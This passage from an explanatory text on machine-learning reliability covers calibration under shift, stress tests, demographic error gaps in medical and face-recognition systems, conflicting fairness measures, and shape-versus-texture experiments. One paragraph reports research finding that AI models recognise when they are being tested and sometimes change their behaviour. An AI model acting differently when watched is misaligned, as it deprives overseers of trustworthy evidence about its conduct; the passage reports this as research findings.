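where nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If 600 answers have 95 per cent confidence but are right 90 per cent of the time, and 400 have 70 per cent confidence but are right 60 per cent of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The usual repair is temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no question, the network turns a raw output z into a probability, and engineers divide z by a fixed number T first:

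p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

An output of z = 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.82 when T is 2. Engineers choose the T that best fits held-out data. Dividing z by T never moves a probability across 0.5, so the network's answers stay the same at that threshold.

A model's calibration can change with the data, because it depends on how often the model's answers are right. Consider the background rule, which labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel, always with 95 per cent confidence. On held-out photographs it is right 95 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and temperature scaling has nothing to correct. If each animal appears equally often on grass and sand, the rule is right half of the time with the same confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.45. For cows at the beach it is always wrong, and its ECE is 0.95.

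Real networks often follow this pattern. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that Ovadia and colleagues showed calibration gets worse under distribution shift, even where accuracy partly survives. According to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), one possible reason is that changes in weather, lighting or sensors mostly alter fine visual detail, which networks use as a shortcut to very confident answers.

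*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tried three repairs on models for satellite images. Temperature scaling, tuned on clear images, barely changed one model's ECE under heavy cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Combining several classifiers helped a little. The third method roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Calibration can also vary with the seed. In the retina experiment, D'Amour and colleagues found two copies whose calibration was nearly identical on every familiar camera but clearly different on the new one.

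*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models tend to be underconfident on familiar images. Under real-world shifts, their expected calibration error (ECE) fell, while that of older networks rose. But shifts still tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy in every design, so the improvement may come partly from two errors cancelling out. For example, a model that is 80 per cent confident but right 88 per cent of the time becomes well calibrated if a new scanner lowers its accuracy to 80 per cent, and overconfident if accuracy falls further. Researchers have long evaluated most new calibration methods only on data from the same source as the training data, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), so a hospital should check calibration on its own patients.

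### What further tests can find

A stress test checks a requirement that the held-out test does not. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds, all of which a hospital could apply to its X-ray classifier:

- A *stratified* test reports the score separately for each subgroup, such as patients with and without a chest drain.
- A *shifted* test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as X-rays from a new scanner.
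- A *contrastive* test changes one thing in an input and compares the outputs, as when a technician covers the letter on an X-ray.

Developers can use tests on altered data to choose among networks with equal held-out scores, or to decide how to change the training. D'Amour and colleagues examined networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Fifteen versions had similar held-out scores, but when the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the times scored just as well on the held-out test, so developers could remove that dependence without losing accuracy. If a shortcut scores better than the intended rule, however, removing it would lower the held-out score.

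Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On each standard test, all the copies scored within about one point of each other. But their scores on different stress tests, such as those with spelling errors or added negations, were mostly only weakly related, so each requirement needs its own test.

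Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that AI models often recognise when they are being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. The effect does not necessarily make a model look better, since all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

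Reporting results by subgroup can reveal failures that an average conceals, and it is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*. But it requires a record of who belongs to each subgroup, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter clinically do not always match the information developers have. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but nobody had recorded which NIH test images showed chest drains until a radiologist became suspicious. It is also not feasible to report every possible subgroup, because ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 combinations, and a test set of 1,000 patients would have fewer than one patient per combination on average.

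Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find unrecorded subgroups. In one, experts list and label the subgroups in advance, but they can miss some, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. In another, a radiologist looks for patterns in the errors. This is how the chest drain subgroup was found, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern.

The third way is to have software group the images by the network's activations, then look for groups with many errors. Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17 per cent of a high-error group and 84 per cent of a low-error one, so a person who compared the groups could have spotted the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points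 out a deeper difficulty in that training encourages networks to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label. If a network's activations contain no trace of a difference between two scanners, software that groups images by those activations cannot separate the two scanners' images, even if the network makes more errors on one scanner's images.

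## How errors come to fall unequally on groups of people

When a network makes more errors on people of one race, sex or age, the remedy depends on the cause. More training images of the group will help if the network was trained on too few, but not if the labels on those images are wrong.

### Too few examples of a group

Training reduces the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose 5 per cent of the training images show women and the rest show men. A change to the weights that raises the average loss on women by 0.10 still lowers the overall loss if it reduces the average loss on men by 0.006.

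In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues measured how the share of women in the training X-rays affects networks that detect 14 chest diseases. They kept the number of cases of each disease the same and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Networks trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the smaller group made up a quarter of the data, the networks did significantly worse on it than when trained on equal numbers of men and women. Networks trained on equal numbers did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone.

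The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that label a face as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table gives the percentage of faces each system got wrong in 2017.

| System | All | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
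|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The gap also appeared among the South African members, whose pictures were sharp and consistent, so poor photographs from some parliaments do not fully explain it. Tests on two existing collections of faces would have missed much of the gap, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other. The companies did not disclose their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish the cause. They suggest that dark skin may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training images.

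### Face recognition since 2018

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It has become far more accurate, but some products still have large gaps in error rates between groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports figures from NIST, the US standards institute, for one algorithm from 2023. With the same match threshold for everyone, the algorithm wrongly matched two different people about once in 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and once in 72 between Nigerian women over 65.

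The gap matters more when software searches a database. If *m* is the false match rate and each comparison is independent, a search of *N* faces produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ.

In a database with 100 people from the same group as the person in the photograph, that is 0.6 per cent for the young Polish men and 75 per cent for the older Nigerian women. Some search algorithms do not follow this formula, so NIST tests searches separately.

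Too few training images of a group can cause false matches, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. Failures to match two photographs of the same person often have a different cause, such as a camera that underexposes dark skin. Better lighting could fix the underexposure but would not prevent false matches, which occur even with excellent photographs.

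British police use face recognition to compare pictures of unknown suspects with custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software in their national database, using 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity. In the table, a hit is a search that found the right person, and a false positive is a search that returned a candidate although the person was not in the database.

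| Threshold | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Hits: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people doesn't accurately describe either group. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but created a gap between groups in the rate of correct matches. Liberty Investigates reports in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully opposed a measure against the bias because it gave them fewer potential suspects.

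A false positive harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the picture. Who is wrongly listed as a candidate also depends on whom the police search for. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top false candidates and White men 4 per cent. When the National Physical Laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women made up 9 per cent and White men 29 per cent.

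Large gaps between groups can be avoided. The algorithm that the British government chose for a new national service has accurate settings with no significant variation between groups, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). But "no significant variation" can mean that a test was too small to detect a difference. In a test with 401 volunteers, the older software gave false positives in 1.2 per cent of searches for Black women and none for White women at a threshold of 0.85, yet this difference was not statistically significant.

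Laboratory results may not hold on the street. *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* (Biometric Update) describes two tests of software that scans passers-by. In the laboratory, the software found 89 per cent of the people on a watchlist, with no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. In a field test with paid actors, it found 50.7 per cent, and was more likely to identify men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups.

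### A target that stands in badly for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found a fault that balanced data would not have fixed. They studied commercial software of the kind American hospitals use to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. The software predicted what each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

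The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital with their later health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. They calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of the patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Average figures for Black and White patients show why cost is a misleading measure of health needs. Care cost $8,442 a year for a Black patient and $7,540 for a White patient, but Black patients had an average of 1.90 active illnesses and White patients 1.20. Spending per illness was therefore about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Unequal access to care lowers spending on Black patients, so even a perfect prediction of cost would understate their needs.

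The fault lay in the target and does not require a deep network. A simple formula that predicted cost equally well would also have had it. Testing on held-out data would not have revealed it, because the test would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. When the researchers changed the target by combining predictions of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with a given score fell by 84 per cent.

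### Labels that repeat human errors

Developers can choose the right target and still train on labels that are less accurate for one group. Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups, but doctors recorded every case in the first group and only half the cases in the second. A network that reproduces these records exactly gets a perfect score when tested against them, but it misses half of the sick people in the second group.

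Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists have graded as equally severe. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, or the grades might miss damage visible in the X-rays. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on X-rays labelled with the patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grades. The grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions for 43 per cent. The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the grading system missed, and a network trained on the grades would have learned to miss them too.

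Biased arrest records are harder to replace. Pierson and colleagues could use the patients' own reports, but courts have no comparable record of crimes the police never detected.

### Race in an X-ray

A hospital might try to prevent racial bias by withholding patients' race from the network. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus call this approach "fairness through unawareness" in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. It fails when the network can infer race from other data. In *Reading Race* (2021), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. In the version published in 2022, the AUC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55 and the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither explains the networks' performance.

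The networks could still identify race when the researchers cropped the images, degraded them or added noise, although clinical experts cannot identify it from the same images. If a network relied on race and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the X-rays could not tell. A network that can detect race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis, but it could use race as a shortcut wherever a disease is more common in one group.

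Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks do this, mainly with chest X-rays from several countries. Networks that encoded more information about race, sex or age tended to have larger gaps in their error rates between groups. Standard corrections narrowed the gaps on data from the original source with little loss of accuracy. But the networks that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new hospitals. Networks that encoded the least demographic information lost less of their fairness there.

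### Audits of language models

A language model can infer a person's group from a name or a phrase in a medical record. Auditors check whether this affects the model's output with contrastive tests, which change only that detail. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, one without demographic details and 31 that described the patient as belonging to different groups. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often when the same case described the patient as having a high income.

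Whether a model appears biased in hiring can depend on how realistic the test is. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked models to decide which applicants to interview. Short instructions against bias appeared to work in simple tests. When the researchers added details of a real company and told the models to be selective, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Nothing in the models' written reasoning indicated that race or sex had played a part.

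These audits tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not apply to newer ones. Experiments that change names can also underestimate discrimination, as Kusner and Loftus explain, because few other aspects of race are as easy to change. A model might treat two names alike and still give less credit for attending a college where most students are Black.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

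Even with good data and the right target, people have to decide which errors to equalise across groups. A healthy person who wants to know the risk of a false alarm needs the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy people whom the system flags as sick. A doctor deciding how seriously to take an alarm needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are sick.

Measures of this kind are easy to confuse. *Gender Shades* defines its error rate as one minus the predictive value. It also states that Microsoft's system made no errors on South African men, yet its "true positive rate" column gives 84.2 per cent for the darker-skinned men among them. The figures are consistent only if the published error rate is in fact the share of each group that a system mislabelled, as in the table above.

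Suppose an X-ray classifier has a sensitivity and a predictive value of 80 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The share of patients who have pneumonia, called the base rate, is a half in group A and a fifth in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 500 | 200 |
| Sick patients flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
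| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A healthy patient in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. The developer could make the false positive rate 20 per cent in both groups, but the classifier would then flag 160 healthy patients in group B. Only half of the alarms in that group would be correct, compared with 80 per cent in group A.

The conflict follows from the definitions. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *v* the predictive value, the false positive rate is

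f = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

When two groups have the same sensitivity and predictive value but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system flags no sick people or every alarm is correct. A better network can reduce the difference by raising the predictive value. With a predictive value of 95 per cent, the false positive rates would be 4.2 and 1.1 per cent.

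Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, during a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a higher-risk rating, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The developer replied that the ratings had similar predictive value for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

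Those rates came from arrests, though, so part of the difference may reflect policing rather than crime. The formula treats the labels as correct and can't be used to check them. The choice between the measures also depends on what happens to the people a system flags. If a flag leads to jail, a high false positive rate means more people who pose no danger lose their freedom. If it leads to extra nursing, a false positive does little harm to the patient, and a group has more reason to complain about low sensitivity.

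### Comparing a biased system with people

A court or hospital that rejects a biased system usually goes back to human decisions, which may be worse. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared software with judges on bail decisions in New York City, which determine whether defendants await trial in jail. The software predicted whether a defendant would fail to return to court, using decision trees rather than a deep network.

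Comparing error rates for Black and white defendants is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Error rates calculated only from released defendants can mislead, since judges chose whom to release. If judges release only the Black defendants who seem safest but a wider range of white defendants, the Black defendants in the data will seem less risky than Black defendants in general.

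Kleinberg and colleagues compared software with judges by using the fact that some judges release more people than others, even though cases are assigned largely by chance. For example, a lenient and a strict judge might each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 136 fail to return. From the lenient judge's 900, the software picks the 100 with the highest predicted risk and jails them instead. If 60 of those 100 had failed to return, then 120 of the remaining 800 failed to return. The software would therefore release as many people as the strict judge, with 16 fewer failures to return. The researchers know the outcome for all 800 because the lenient judge released them.

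This method can test only decisions to jail more people. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the software could reduce failures to return by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more failures. It could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. The assumption would be wrong if judges had noticed signs of risk in court that were not in the records, although the software also did better in the comparison between judges.

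A comparison with human performance is a good reason to accept an imperfect system when people and software handle the same cases, someone can check the outcomes independently, and each group does at least as well with the software. An overall comparison is not enough, because software can make fewer errors in total but more in one group. Suppose doctors miss 20 per cent of cases in every group, while a network misses 8 per cent in a group that accounts for nine tenths of the cases and 30 per cent in a group that accounts for the rest. The network misses 10.2 per cent overall, about half as many as the doctors, but patients in the smaller group are better off with the doctors.

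Comparing a network with people also hides harm when the people's decisions serve as the correct answers. If radiologists' grades of knee X-rays had been treated as correct, both the radiologists and a network that copied them would have seemed fair. A network that matches the average human error rate can still make matters worse for some people. One biased manager may turn down an applicant whom another would hire, but if every employer uses the same model, an applicant it rejects will be rejected everywhere.

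Human review may not correct a system's unequal errors. Grother considers face recognition software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, and lists fatigue, lack of training and faces from an unfamiliar demographic group among the conditions that make people worse. The candidates a reviewer sees are also hard to reject by eye, because they are the ones the software rated most similar. People have some advantages, such as spotting a small feature that rules out a match or using other evidence in the case, but police don't always use that evidence. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, describes a woman who was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not.

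## Experiments that show people and networks the same images

Comparing error rates can show that a network does worse than people, but not which features of an image each used. To find that out, researchers use the methods of psychophysics. They change one property of an image at a time and compare the effects on people's and networks' answers.

### Giving people and networks the same task

People and networks normally name objects under very different conditions. A network trained on ImageNet spreads its confidence over 1,000 narrow labels, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, where most people would just say "dog". People can also look for as long as they like. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reduced these differences with the following procedure:

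1. A person sees an image for 200 milliseconds.
2. A noise pattern replaces the image for another 200 milliseconds.
3. The person clicks on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair.
4. A network receives the same image. The researchers add up its probabilities for all the narrow labels in each category, and the category with the highest total counts as its answer.

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.25 to "tabby cat", 0.15 to "beagle" and 0.15 to "German shepherd", and spreads the rest thinly over other labels. Its top label is a cat, but its answer is "dog" because the two dog labels add up to 0.30.

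Visual signals travel forwards from the eye, but later areas of the brain also send signals back to earlier ones. Standard image classifiers have no such feedback, so the researchers showed each image briefly to give people as little time as possible to use theirs.

The researchers collected 82,880 answers in twelve experiments, most with five or six people. Psychophysics studies often measure a few people very precisely instead of many people roughly.

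### Networks that fail on unfamiliar noise

The researchers distorted photographs in a different way in each experiment, usually in several steps from intact to barely recognisable. Three well-known networks did about as well as people on photographs with the colours removed or altered. People did slightly better on low-contrast images, and much better on images that were blurred, rotated or covered in random noise.

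As the images got worse, the networks also began to favour a few answers. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall in category i. Entropy is 4 bits if a viewer uses all 16 categories equally often and 0 if the viewer always gives the same answer. Every category had the same number of images, and people's answers stayed spread across the categories. One network, ResNet-152, called almost every image with strong noise a bottle. Its accuracy alone would not have revealed that its errors were so uniform.

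When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on distorted images, each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, but the improvement rarely carried over to other distortions. The clearest example involved uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on one were close to chance on the other.

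Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. The researchers trained a network on eight kinds of image, which included only one of the two kinds of noise, and it learned to handle all eight. On the other kind of noise, its accuracy was between 11 and 14 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for guessing and above 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise. Developers also cannot train a network on every distortion that a camera might produce.

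### Images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another

These failures do not reveal which features the networks used. Many researchers believed that networks recognise objects as people do, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Others suspected that networks rely on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. Ordinary photographs cannot settle this, because a photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, and a network could use either to recognise it.

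In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first showed people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) images with the texture removed. CNNs are image networks that apply the same small filters at every position. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. But the networks had trained on photographs, so the unfamiliar style of the images might have caused the errors.

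The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs but combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study recognised. They then merged an object and a texture using style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both sources inside a trained network.

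The two matches differ in whether position counts. For the shape, the network's activations have to match those for the object at each position. For the texture, the new image has to match a table of numbers called a Gram matrix,

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ Fᵢ(x)Fⱼ(x),

where Fᵢ(x) is the response of filter i at position x. Because the sum covers all positions, the table records which features occur together but not where they are. The result might be a cat with the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant.

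Ten people classified 1,280 of these images in the usual way. Their instructions said that there was no right answer. The researchers then calculated

shape bias = nₛ/(nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
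| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When an image combined a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, people saw a cat, while the networks mostly answered "elephant". In a control experiment, the researchers asked another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but their answers still favoured shape. In a second control, the researchers used silhouettes filled with textures. People again favoured shape, and the networks favoured texture less strongly than before.

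### Training on repainted photographs

To test whether the design of the networks caused their bias towards texture, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes largely intact but made texture useless for predicting the label. The shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The table shows how often the correct label was among the network's top five predictions.

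| Training images | Ordinary test images | Repainted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Repainted | 82.6% | 79.0% |

A network trained on ordinary photographs was almost useless on repainted ones, while one trained on repainted photographs worked fairly well on both. The researchers also tested a network that can combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels but cannot use how the patches are arranged. It scored 70 per cent on ordinary photographs and 10 per cent when trained and tested on repainted ones. Small patches are therefore enough to label most of ImageNet, so training does little to make a network learn more than this texture shortcut.

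The network trained on repainted images also performed better on almost every graded distortion except blur, although it had seen none of them in training. The researchers attributed this to its use of shape, since noise, rain and snow disturb texture more than outlines. Their results on 15 other kinds of image damage make this explanation doubtful. On that test, where lower scores are better, the ordinary network scored 76.7 and the one trained only on repainted images scored 77.3, despite its strong shape bias. A network trained on both kinds of image scored 69.3, so the variety of the training images may have mattered more than shape.

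### Removing one cue at a time

The experiment became the standard way to measure what image networks rely on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that its design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. They make three objections:

- Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so an answer that matches the "texture" may rest on something else.
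- The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it a larger area than the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons, and the icons were silhouettes.

They also object to testing cues against each other, because viewers may rely on a conspicuous cue even if they could manage without it. They instead weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using nine large pieces to disturb the overall shape and 36 small ones to disturb local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. To remove colour, they turned the image grey.

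Twenty people and twelve networks classified images from the same 16 categories. This time the people chose from written names and could also click "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

| Viewer | Nine pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
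| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Cutting an image into 36 pieces and shuffling them leaves the texture within each piece intact. A network that relied mainly on texture should therefore cope, but the basic ResNet-50 lost 72 per cent of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. Modern training reduced the loss to 38 per cent without changing the basic design.

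The researchers did not remove equal amounts of texture and shape, which makes the comparison between the two cues less secure. By their measures, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture in an image, while shuffling 36 pieces left about 18 per cent of the shape. The network might have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy if smoothing had removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape.

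Shuffled and smoothed images are also unfamiliar to a network, the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to stop using silhouettes. The cuts between shuffled pieces create false edges, and a network may fail because of those edges rather than the missing shape. Modern training often hides or alters parts of images, which could make shuffled ones less unfamiliar. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

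Most of the ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture than the others did. Results from photographs of cats and cars are therefore a poor guide to what a medical network uses. A hospital whose X-rays have no colour would need to run its own test.

### Problems with the shape-bias score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often a network recognised either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network whose answers match the shape on 8 per cent of the images and the texture on 2 per cent. Its shape bias is 8/(8 + 2), or 80 per cent. A network that matches the shape on 80 per cent and the texture on 20 per cent has the same shape bias, although it recognises one or the other in ten times as many images.

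The cue-conflict test can make a damaged network look improved. Engineers often store a network's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing time. When Kim and colleagues did this to several ResNets in stages, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but the preference for shape measured by the cue-conflict test rose. In Kim and colleagues' own test, the networks got worse at using both shape and texture.

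Many of the cue-conflict images are also hard to make out. The researchers asked 88 people to identify the shapes in some images and the textures in others, then measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. This weakens the human half of the original result. People may have clicked on the shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was, which would also explain why they kept doing so when the instructions told them to choose the texture.

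The 16 answer categories affect the networks' scores too. If a network's top label is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without a "rabbit" category records "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 labels, the average CNN matched the shape on 4 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21 per cent. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. For the same networks and images, these averages give a shape bias of 16 per cent with all the labels and 40 per cent with the restricted ones.

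Kim and colleagues built a replacement that presents each cue separately. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. People agreed much more on these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in its ranking of all the labels. If the correct label comes first for one image and fourth for another, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

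On this test, texture made up 49 per cent of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, while the cue-conflict test had measured a 77 per cent preference for texture. Networks more sensitive to both cues also tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs.

The new test also has a weakness, because the researchers validated it by checking whether it gave the results they expected from various training methods. For example, they did not expect that training networks to resist tiny malicious changes to images would make them favour shape more. The researchers count it against the cue-conflict test that it showed a large increase where the new test showed none. But if this training does make networks favour shape more, the cue-conflict result was correct.

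### What survives of the texture claim

Cue-conflict experiments measure whether a network follows shape or texture when the two disagree, while experiments that remove a cue measure how much accuracy the network loses without it. A network that could recognise every object equally well from its shape or its texture, but followed the shape whenever they disagreed, would have a shape bias of 100 per cent yet lose no accuracy if the shape were removed. People come close to this in one respect, since they followed shape almost every time in the cue-conflict experiment but kept 96.5 per cent of their accuracy when the overall shape was broken into nine shuffled pieces.

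The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, so a picture packed with bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of one of those bottles as local shape. On either definition, the basic ResNet-50 depended on small-scale detail much more than people did. On the same images, smoothing the texture reduced the network's accuracy by 20 per cent and people's by 2 per cent.

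The claim that CNNs are texture-biased by nature has not held up, and the original experiment did not support it. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias came from the training data, because the same network design learned to favour shape when trained on repainted photographs. The size of the gap between people and networks is also in doubt. The figures of 22 per cent for ResNet-50 and 96 per cent for people depend on unclear textures and on the choice of answer categories, so they do not reliably measure how much either relies on shape.

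### Newer networks and models that use language

CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came closest to people in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues. After the 36 pieces were shuffled, it kept 75.8 per cent of its accuracy and people kept 76.3 per cent of theirs. Three other transformers, which are newer networks that can directly relate distant parts of an image, kept between 64 and 73 per cent. Newer networks as a group were not as close to people, and EfficientNet was even more fragile than the basic ResNet-50, despite its modern training.

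Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, though the cue-conflict test detected it clearly in only one. Three versions of DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, favoured shape on both tests, so a network can learn to favour shape without language.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models on the cue-conflict images with different instructions. Asking a neutral question often produced much the same answers as asking for the shape. Asking for the texture shifted the answers further, while the share that matched either the shape or the texture stayed almost the same. The models therefore had information about texture that they did not normally use. The wording changed the balance between shape and texture but did not fundamentally change which cue the models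 relied on.

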